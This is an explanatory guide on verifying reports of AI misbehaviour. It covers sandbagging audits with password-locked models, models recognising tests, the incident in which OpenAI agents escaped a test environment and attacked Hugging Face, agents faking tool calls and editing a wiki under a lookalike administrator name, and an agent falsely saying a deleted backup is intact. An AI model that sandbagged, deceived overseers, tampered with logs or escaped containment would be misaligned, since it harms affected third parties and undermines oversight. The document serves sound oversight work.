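| Refusal | The model openly declines some questions | Count refusals separately from wrong answers |
| Formatting | The content is right but the automatic grader rejects it | Have a person grade a sample |
| Token limit | Answers stop before the conclusion | Raise the limit and rerun |
| Safety filter or substitute model | The response contains a block code or another model's name | Check the response data |
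| Restriction by the developer | Quality drops on one subject in every setting | Check the documentation and ask the developer |

Refusals alone can make a model score far below its ability. If the model can answer 80 of the 100 chemistry questions but refuses 30 at random, its expected score is 56% (0.7 × 80). It has concealed nothing, since the refusals are visible in the transcript. When Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, they found frequent refusals but no confirmed sabotage.

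A score well below chance may be a sign of sandbagging. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. It would get 12 or fewer only about once in 1,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that something is steering it away from correct answers. Trick questions or mistakes in the answer key can also give an honest model a score this low. A sandbagging model can avoid such a low score by imitating a weaker model, including its mistakes.

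### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could catch sandbagging models. The researchers, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team trained five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

The two sandbaggers were "password-locked", meaning the red team had trained them to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. Each had to score at least 10 points higher with the password on at least one evaluation, which showed that it had the ability. The three benign models could lose no more than 5 points in training, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

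In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple calculations on a model's internal activity meant to detect deception. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three benign models, so only one of its four accusations was right. The odd habits made innocent results look suspicious and also made the probes less reliable.

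In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models further. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, so at least two of its three remaining errors were false alarms. Training on a single correct demonstration from the evaluation brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. But this sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in score could reveal unused ability without showing that a model had been sandbagging.

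Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate how often these methods work in general. The red team was also trying to fool the investigators. In an easier trial game, reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked, though the blue team still missed one sandbagger. A model that writes out its plan to underperform might be easier to catch than the password-locked models in this study. But one that sandbags to protect its own goals might resist the training that unlocked them.

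Staff at an outside channel investigating a closed model usually have only transcripts and prompts, which were the least effective tools in the game. For a serious report, they should ask the developer or an auditor with training access to train the model on a few correct demonstrations. If its score hardly changes, sandbagging becomes less likely. If its score jumps, the developer has underestimated what the model can do, which matters for safety even if nobody can establish why the model scored lower before.

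### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test of its conduct may behave well until the test is over, which would make an honest reporter look like a liar. Suppose the backup agent deletes the backup in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of the staff's runs, they will see a deletion in about 1% of runs on average. Their chance of seeing at least one deletion in 59 runs will then be about 45%, instead of the 95% they expected.

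A model may also behave worse when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, doing things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured both suspicion that the surroundings were artificial and suspicion that the exercise was really a test of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

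In the researchers' 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The three later models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

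A clean result can also be misleading if the agent held back because the attack was difficult. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was mostly about harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where an attack is easier, so the staff should record why an agent stopped as well as whether it did.

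Testers can make a test more realistic, as Souly and colleagues did, and then check whether it worked. They can search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, or ask the model afterward what the exercise was for. The two methods can give very different results. Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked, but raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question itself may have suggested a test, but the model may also have recognized the test without writing that it had.

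The staff can also report the behavior separately for runs with and without such remarks. If the agent deleted the backup in 5 of 100 runs without them and 0 of 400 with them, the overall rate of 1% would hide the 5% rate in runs without the remarks. This comparison is not a proper experiment, since the agent may become suspicious in the runs where the setup is least realistic. To test the effect of suspicion directly, the tester can remove a clue, such as an oddly empty disk, from a random half of the runs.

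A model can say it is in a simulation when it isn't. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such remarks in 0.76% of its models' real internal work, and they recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model said the test wasn't real. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any finding, including one about a model that also says its work isn't real while handling a customer's files.

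To check a report of sandbagging, the tester needs the model to recognize that it is being evaluated in one half of the comparison, because that may trigger the poor performance. A test disguised as ordinary use would measure the model's ability but miss the sandbagging.

### The lesson of the talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, argue that much research on scheming repeats the mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

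They see the same weaknesses in claims about AI. Researchers pick out striking transcripts without saying how often such behavior occurs. They often omit control conditions and don't specify what a more ordinary explanation would predict. They also use words such as "intend" and "know" as if the evidence had established a mental state. In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it took unethical steps to do so. The prompt may have cued that behavior, as Nim's trainers cued his signs.

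The criticism applies even more strongly to an anonymous report, which is usually a single striking transcript chosen by someone it alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

A single anecdote is enough to show that something can happen. UK AISI made this point about its own incident, calling the behavior "possible, sustained, and new" while declining to say how common it was. One authenticated attack on a stranger's project shows that an agent can attempt one, although an anecdote could not settle a question like whether a chimpanzee has grammar. When the report is of a harmful action, knowing that it can happen may be the main thing people need.

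Claims about motive need more evidence, and the October replay met several of the critics' demands, but not all. It compared models, varied the information they had, and counted the runs in which they stopped as well as those in which they continued. However, the researchers used another language model to classify the runs, and "motivated reasoning" is the kind of mental term that Summerfield and colleagues warn about, though the replay paper ties it to measurable patterns in the answers.

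Before the test, the staff handling the backup report can write down what they would expect to see if the agent were merely mistaken. They can then describe the result without guessing at a mental state, as in "In 24 of 60 runs, the agent said the backup was intact after its own folder listing showed it was missing." Another team can check that statement. The staff should offer the interpretation that "the agent lied to protect itself" only if the false assurances became rare when the agent had nothing to hide.

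## Investigating events that cannot be rerun

Repeated runs can't settle every report. An insider may describe something an unreleased model did once on the company's own servers. A customer may complain about a version the developer has since retired, or about a single act in a live system whose files have changed. In these cases, investigators have to rely on the original logs, traces on other people's computers, and witnesses who don't depend on one another.

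### Logs and traces

The original log is usually the fullest record, but the company under suspicion holds it, and the agent may have been able to alter it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes they found were small and easy to spot. Even so, a log is better evidence if the agent could not write to it.

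Neither the agent nor its developer can easily change a trace on another party's system, and such a trace can reveal an attack before the developer knows it has anything to investigate. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own records and announced the break-in on July 16. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

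The two companies' records also support each other. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruder's access on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. Neither company copied the date from the other's logs.

Public websites can also preserve evidence of what agents did. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Outsiders could tell that on May 26 the agents began making some edits under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for months without disclosing it.

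Investigators should get as close as they can to the original record, because summaries tend to depart from it. Hugging Face published a timeline of roughly 17,600 actions by the intruder. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes them as taking place over four and a half days, while The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives two and a half. The writers may have counted from different starting points, but someone checking a tip about a particular day would need the timeline itself.

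Records also disappear, so investigators need to preserve them before reading them. IST reports that a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to keep its records of the incident. A newsroom or an independent channel can only ask a company to keep its records.

### Three investigations compared

Three investigations from 2026 show how much the results depend on access. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for cases where its models had attacked real systems. METR and Redwood investigators examined the OpenAI agents. METR also compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of incidents from several companies.

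| | Anthropic's scan | The OpenAI inquiry | METR's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked | Anthropic, using Claude to read what a first search had flagged | Three outside investigators, using GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading | METR, using one model to search public documents and another to grade incidents |
| What they had | About 481 million of the company's own transcripts | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts, and conversations with nine researchers | METR's own tests, public documents and two cases that companies shared anonymously |
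| What they could not check | Whether the scan missed incidents unlike the known ones | The main model, most events outside one week, and the role of training | Incidents that companies had not noticed or had kept to themselves |

Anthropic's scan had by far the most data. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises and announced three incidents on July 30. It had left the search to an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, before METR had read any of it. The company then found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing set.

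Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the known cases again is a good test of a search, but four is a small number. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5 to the fourth power). All four also came from exercises the same outside partner had built, so the test is weak evidence of how well the scan would recognize a different kind of incident.

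Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It has published the full transcript of the incident that worries it most, so outsiders can dispute the new interpretation too. Its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

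**The OpenAI inquiry** had outside investigators but tighter limits. The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the material came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

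The investigators got better data by continuing to ask for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way would tend to leave out agents that knew about the attack and stayed away from it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

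The investigators could not question or rerun the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it even to its own researchers. The agents may also have been able to edit the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had obtained administrator permissions by July 19. METR thinks significant tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out.

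Reading the transcripts was another weak point. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits to delegate most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

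Critics called the inquiry too small and too narrow. Some refused to call it independent, since OpenAI chose the dates, could edit the result and will decide whether to invite METR again. Others thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they saw that the agents had begun cooperating before the week under study. The investigators reply that the agreed scope, which their report spells out, did not include causes. They took no payment, and OpenAI brought them back twice with more data. They stand by their conclusions but concede that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgment calls in the drafting.

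The objections about scope are correct that the inquiry can't establish why the agents behaved as they did, or whether they had done so before. They weaken its account of what happened that week less, because that account rests on tens of thousands of messages and fits Hugging Face's records. The concession about drafting is a reason to trust the report's counts more than its tone.

OpenAI's account does not fill all the gaps. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But Forlini notes that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The report also drew on METR and Redwood's work, so it does not independently confirm the findings they share.

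METR's catalogue covers 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies supplied the other 2 on condition of anonymity. A Claude model graded each incident on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. Many incidents were hard to grade because the public material gave little detail. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

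Catalogues like this can't yet be used the way accident databases are. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare support both the review of single cases and the analysis of many together. Of the catalogue's 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, so comparing the companies on those numbers would mostly measure how much each one publishes.

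The catalogue grew from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. This access let METR produce incidents in its own tests, but it still learned what had gone wrong inside the companies mostly from what they chose to disclose.

### The investigation METR wants

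METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open a deeper investigation into the worst ones, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. According to The Decoder, they would determine which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove that cause.

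Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. In the most thorough investigation, the developer would retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker one first to release the basic facts.

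The OpenAI inquiry resembled that quicker version. Besides causes and any wider pattern, it left out whether the agents would have done worse things.

Investigators need permission to publish what they find as well as access to evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Without that right, readers could not tell a weak case from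 a strong one whose evidence had been removed.

### Tips that tell someone where to look

An anonymous tip about an event that nobody can rerun will rarely prove anything on its own, but it can help people with access work out where to look. "The new model keeps getting out" is nearly useless. A hypothetical useful tip would be "On May 12, the firewall log for the evaluation servers shows outgoing connections from a model that was supposed to be offline." It names a date, a system and a record, so someone with access can check the claim.

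A tip that points to specific records saves investigators a lot of searching. Anthropic escalated 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person reading nonstop would need about 175 years to read them all, while a tip that narrowed the search to 300 transcripts would leave 50 hours of work. Anthropic's first scan failed because it didn't cover every exercise with internet access, and an employee who knew that could have corrected it with a one-sentence tip.

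Pointing to a record is also safer than leaking it, because the reporter doesn't have to copy a confidential file and the recipient doesn't have to authenticate one. But many systems record who opened which log, so a precise tip can still expose the reporter. The channel can hide the precise target by requesting a broader set of records, such as the firewall logs of all evaluation servers for all of May. It should ask the developer to preserve those records before it says what it expects to find in them.

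The record may be missing because the reporter has the wrong day, the company deleted the log on its normal schedule, or the story is false. Staff can check for a wrong date by searching a few days on either side. To tell routine deletion from a false story, they need to know how long the company keeps such logs and whether neighboring entries survive.

### What a denial is worth

If someone had told OpenAI on July 17 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a spokesperson could have denied it in good faith, because the company's monitoring had missed the attack.

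Suppose the staff think a report has a 50% chance of being true, and they estimate that the developer would deny 95% of false reports and 60% of true ones. A denial should then lower their estimate only to about 39% (0.60 ÷ 1.55). Suppose instead that outside investigators search the logs, and that they would find a real event 80% of the time and never invent one. If they find nothing, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 17% (0.2 ÷ 1.2). These percentages are made up, but in this example the search lowers the estimate more because the investigators are less likely to miss a real event than the developer is to deny one.

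When outsiders can't check for themselves, a company's denial is more credible if it describes the search, because "We found no evidence" could mean that nobody looked. Anthropic's account of its scan gives the number of transcripts, the kinds it covered, what the first stage looked for and how the scan did on known cases. Readers still have to trust the company's figures, but they can see where the search might have failed, and a later leak or lawsuit could prove a specific statement false.

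An outside investigation strengthens a denial only for what the investigators could examine. The METR and Redwood inquiry can't support a claim that nothing important happened after July 13, because the investigators had no transcripts from later dates. Before the staff count a clean result against the reporter, they should check whether the investigation covered the dates and systems in the tip.

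### When a second report adds something

Corroboration means support from a source that would probably not have agreed if the claim were false. Suppose 5% of reports of a certain kind are true, and a detailed account is four times as likely to arrive if the event happened as if it didn't. One such account raises the probability that the report is true from 5% to about 17%. A second independent account raises it to 46%, and a third to 77%. But if the second person only repeated the first person's post, the estimate should stay at 17%.

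The staff can test whether two accounts are independent by asking each witness about something the other has not mentioned in public. Witnesses who saw an event from different positions usually know different things, so an engineer might remember the error message while someone in finance remembers the unexpected bill. If two accounts share a rare mistake, such as the same wrong model name, one probably comes from the other. People who ran an evaluation together have usually talked about it since, so even if they are honest, their accounts may be weaker evidence than two independent ones. A record from another company is often stronger evidence than another colleague's account.

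People who are afraid to report may each be waiting for someone else to go first. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows* (2012), mainly for sexual harassment. A victim deposits a sealed complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after receiving another complaint against the same person. No one has to come forward alone, and a deposit dated before the other complaints became public is good evidence that the witness did not copy them. The Harvard prototype for technology workers uses the same idea.

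An escrow that holds reports until two match will lose some true ones. Suppose six people see a model do something dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. An ordinary channel would receive at least one report 74% of the time, but the escrow would receive the two it needs only 34% of the time. The escrow does better only if it makes people more willing to come forward. In this example, it would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 20% to about 38% to do as well as the ordinary channel.

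An escrow is also vulnerable to one person filing twice. An intermediary that knows who the depositors are can reject a duplicate, but in an anonymous system a liar needs only a second account to unseal the reports and make them appear corroborated. Proof of employment helps if the software derives the same secret code every time someone uses the same work address, because the escrow can then detect the repeat without learning the address. This check doesn't stop two colleagues from filing a false story they have agreed on.

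The accused company could also exploit the escrow by depositing a fake complaint to find out whether a real one is waiting. The intermediary should therefore send matched reports only to the investigating channel, without telling the depositors about the match. The channel should treat the reports as two leads and check whether they are independent.

### Acting on a report without exposing the reporter

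The response to a report can reveal who made it, even if the reporting channel never discloses a name. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyzed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has three parties: someone who may be misbehaving, a witness, and an authority that can intervene but cannot verify the witness's report. The accused never sees the report, but he sees whether the authority acts and can threaten to punish the witness if it does.

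Let a be the chance that the authority acts after a report, and b the chance that it acts without one. If the accused punishes the witness whenever the authority acts, and the punishment costs the witness r, then speaking up adds an expected cost of

(a − b) × r

If the authority acts only on reports, b is zero and any action proves that the witness spoke. The accused can then threaten the witness without ever having to carry out the punishment, because a frightened witness stays silent and the authority never acts.

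The authority can weaken the accused's threat to punish people who report him by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes not acting on one. The accused then has to either punish people who said nothing, which harms his own interests, or stop punishing, which weakens the threat. The drawback is that the authority makes some pointless checks and leaves some true reports unanswered.

In a made-up example, there is a 10% chance each month that an insider reports a company, and a regulator inspects after 80% of reports. If the regulator never inspects otherwise, an inspection tells the company for certain that an insider reported it. If the regulator also inspects in 20% of the months without a report, the probability that an inspection followed a report falls to about 31% (0.08 ÷ 0.26). This adds about two inspections a year.

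The model also gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a company with no complaints has no problems. Its staff may be too frightened to report them, and a regulator can't distinguish the two cases from the number of reports alone.

Several of the assumptions hold for AI companies. A developer that receives a request for logs knows that someone is investigating, and it can punish an employee it suspects of making the report, though it has much less power over a customer.

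The assumption that the authority can act whenever it likes carries over least well. A regulator with inspection powers or an auditor with standing access could check at random, but a newsroom can't search a company's logs at all. It can at least send developers routine questions every month, so that a question prompted by a tip doesn't stand out. Regular scans like those Anthropic ran could also disguise searches prompted by tips, if someone outside the company chose some of the search targets. Waiting a random few weeks before acting on a tip would help too, but not when the danger is urgent or the logs are about to expire.

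Unlike the reports in the model, a tip that names a record can often be checked. The authority can then use the record to decide whether the company did wrong, so it doesn't have to trust the witness as much. But it still has to open the record, and the company may notice.

The missing backup case could become impossible to rerun if the developer retired that version of the agent before the staff finished their runs. The staff could then ask the developer to count the sessions from the week of the deletion in which that version deleted a folder with "backup" in its name and later told the user that the backup was intact. The request doesn't single out the user in this case, but the count should include their session. A count of zero would not prove the report false, because the search might have missed the session.

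The staff can test the search by staging a similar session on their own account, using a worthless backup and instructing the model to give the false assurance. They can then ask the developer to include that week and version in the search. If the count misses the staged session, a zero for the user's week is very weak evidence that the reported event didn't happen.

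## Reaching a verdict and publishing it

After these checks, the staff may have a partial log, a set of reruns, a denial from the developer and a dozen strangers repeating the story online. They must estimate how likely the report is to be true and decide what to tell the public.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that the report is true divided by the chance that it is false:

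odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the report is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the staff give the backup report a 10% chance of being true before any reruns, or odds of 1 to 9. "True" here means the agent deletes protected backups in 5% of sessions like the user's. If the report is false, the behavior still has a 2% chance of appearing to reproduce, perhaps because a tester's own script removed the folder. The last three columns of the table give the revised estimate for three starting estimates.

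| Result of the reruns | Chance if true | Chance if false | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion in 5 runs | 77% | 98% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |
| No deletion in 59 runs | 5% | 98% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| At least one deletion in 59 runs | 95% | 2% | 32% | 84% | 98% |

The 84% comes from multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by about 48, which is 95% divided by 2%. That gives odds of about 5.3 to 1.

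Five clean reruns barely change anyone's estimate of how likely the report is to be true. A deletion within 59 runs raises that estimate a great deal, but a person who started at 1% should still think the report is probably false. The starting estimate should therefore come from the channel's own record of similar reports, and the staff should write it down before the reruns. If two of them disagree, they can do the calculation with each estimate and see whether the difference affects what they would publish.

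The estimate also depends on the other assumptions. If a false report had a 10% chance of appearing to reproduce instead of 2%, a deletion would raise the estimate from 10% to only 51%, which is a good reason to have a second team repeat the test. If the true deletion rate were 0.6%, the lowest rate consistent with the user's count, 59 runs without a deletion would lower the estimate from 10% to only about 7%.

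The staff can add other evidence by multiplying again. Suppose the user's cloud storage provider has a record of the deletion, and such a record is three times as likely if the report is true as if it is false. That record alone would raise the probability from 10% to 25%, and a deletion in the reruns would then raise it to 94%. Multiplying works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. The user's screenshot and log are not, because someone who forged one would have forged the other to match.

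Ten copies of one social media post count as one account, not ten independent ones, because people repost false stories as readily as true ones.

All these figures are about the agent, not the user's honesty. Someone could invent a session that happens to describe a real fault.

### Status labels

A probability alone is not much use to the public. Readers who see "8%" can't tell whether the staff suspect a forgery or haven't run enough tests. A one-word verdict such as "confirmed" is worse, because it merges the questions of authenticity, context, recurrence and meaning. A channel can keep these questions separate with a few labels.

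| Label | When to use it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Nobody has checked the report yet | Everything |
| Authentic (context complete or incomplete) | A source outside the reporter's control confirms the evidence | How often the behavior occurs, and why |
| Reproduced in X of N runs | The behavior appeared under stated conditions | Whether the reporter's own transcript is genuine, and what caused the behavior |
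| Not reproduced in N runs | The behavior did not appear under stated conditions | Whether it is rarer than the test could detect, or needs other conditions |
| Interpretation disputed | People agree on what the model did but not on why | The cause or motive |
| Fabricated | There is positive evidence of forgery | Whether the model ever does what the forger described |

A report can have several labels at once, each with a date, the model version and the name of whoever did the check. When a label changes, the old one should stay visible.

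Separate labels let a channel publish the facts before it has settled the motive. UK AISI noticed its agents' attack on a stranger's software project on July 28, 2026 (UK AISI) and published an incident report on August 4 (IST). The replay that bore on the agent's motive did not appear until October 23, so waiting for it would have delayed the report by 80 days. But publishing early leaves the interpretation to others. On August 7, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* carried a headline that agents had gone "rogue" with "a heap of deception".

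A channel must never publicly call a report false just because its staff could not reproduce the behavior. Suppose a channel tests each of 100 true reports 59 times and calls a report false if the behavior never appears. If the behavior occurs in 5% of runs, the channel will wrongly reject about 5 of the 100 reports. If it occurs in 0.6% of runs, the channel will reject about 70. If the developer has already removed the behavior, as Anthropic did within two days with Fable 5's hidden restriction, the channel will reject all of them.

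Readers will also take "false" to mean that the reporter lied or was badly mistaken, and the developer will quote the word for years. "No deletion in 59 runs of version 3.1" is accurate and will remain so even if somebody later finds conditions that trigger a deletion.

A verdict of "fabricated" requires evidence such as the invalid code in the fake Russian propaganda message, or a log entry with a version name that did not exist on the date of the entry. A failed rerun or a developer's denial is not enough.

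### What other systems do with unverified reports

The best-known example of publishing reports before verifying them is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, and the agencies publish the reports with a warning that they may be incomplete, inaccurate or coincidental. People have widely ignored the warning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccination cited deaths in the database as if the vaccines had caused them.

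That is wrong because, in a population where 1% of people die each year, about 1,900 of every 10 million people vaccinated will die within a week of the injection by coincidence. VAERS reports are therefore a poor count of vaccine injuries, but accepting them from anyone has helped prompt investigations. In 2021, the reports helped officials notice rare blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

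The CVE list, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number, records doubts about an entry in the entry itself. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an unsuitable entry gets the tag REJECTED, while one that the vendor or another authority challenges may get the tag DISPUTED. A DISPUTED tag can be temporary or indefinite, as board members discuss in the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

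An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed publication with that tag even when the evidence did not prove a vulnerability existed. It required each party to document its reasons. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a second version of the policy as in force since July 2025.

curl found out how this works in practice. In July 2019 someone told the project that if a user asked the program to wait more than 18 quadrillion seconds between retries, a number would overflow and the program would retry far too soon. The team fixed it as an ordinary bug. Four years later, an anonymous person obtained a CVE number for it (curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023)), and NVD rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, found numerous sites repeating the score only four days after the entry appeared.

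curl asked MITRE, which administers the list, to reject the entry. MITRE refused, because the overflow was real and could cause far more network traffic than the user had asked for, but it added the DISPUTED tag and a note of both views. NVD later cut its score to 3.3.

Stenberg thinks the entry should never have existed. A reader replied under his post that if only a project's maintainers could file entries, vendors would hide their flaws. The same concern applies to any AI reporting channel that lets developers veto reports about their own models. MITRE's compromise of tagging the entry as disputed is sensible because it preserves both the claim and the objection to it. But the tag did little to counter the severity score of 9.8, since sites that copy records can copy the score without the tag.

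AI incident databases mostly rely on what others have published. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that this favors dramatic, emotive stories over technical ones, and that an incident can take days or even months to appear.

In the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* listing, most titles include "Reportedly" or "Allegedly", and each entry shows the number of news reports about it. The wording is honest but not very informative, because "Reportedly" covers both an attack on a real company that Anthropic itself disclosed and a $31.43 purchase with a single report. The number of reports is no better as a measure of reliability. One entry, about a spying campaign that Anthropic identified, has 34 reports, but many of them may be based on the same announcement.

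Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is stricter. It accepts an incident only if its staff have retrieved a source and quoted a sentence from it, and it quarantines everything else. It also separates actual harm from researchers' demonstrations that harm is possible. The registry calls its entries verified, meaning that a source reported the event, not that anyone has checked the source's evidence. Its submission form asks for a primary source's web address and a contact address, so a private report like the one about the backup would probably not be accepted.

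METR's catalogue of agent incidents groups its entries by where they came from, so readers can decide how much to trust each group. A reporting channel could do the same with anonymous reports, as long as the groups are large enough to hide individual reporters.

### Whether warnings and corrections work

Most research on warnings uses news headlines, so it applies only roughly to AI reports. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) found that labels reduced both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by about a quarter. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

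Putting warning labels on some reports can make unlabeled ones seem more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. People rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than when no headlines had warnings, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect. A channel should therefore label every report it publishes, including those nobody has examined.

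Correcting a false accusation helps, but a channel that has published one can't count on a correction to undo all the damage. Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that misinformation still had a small influence on people after it was corrected.

A warning also has no effect on software that doesn't read that part of the record. A developer who commented on Stenberg's post recalled about 50 demands for fixes over four years from users whose scanning programs had found CVE entries in the project's components, though none of the flaws was exploitable there. This is one person's recollection, but the remedy is simple. The channel can put the label in the title and in the same data field as the claim, so that anyone who copies the claim also copies the label.

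### What happened to the 698 incidents

The study of posts on X is a good test of whether people repeat a study's caveats, because so many people wrote about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents, a term that includes misconduct without concealment, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop. They found no sandbagging and wrote that scheming was hard to establish conclusively in any individual case. Most of the incidents barely qualified, and some may have been fake.

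The trouble began in the paper itself, whose abstract gives the figure of 698 "real-world" incidents without mentioning that some may not be authentic. A chart title calls them "AI misalignment incidents". The paper doesn't discuss fakes until several pages later, so a journalist in a hurry may miss that discussion.

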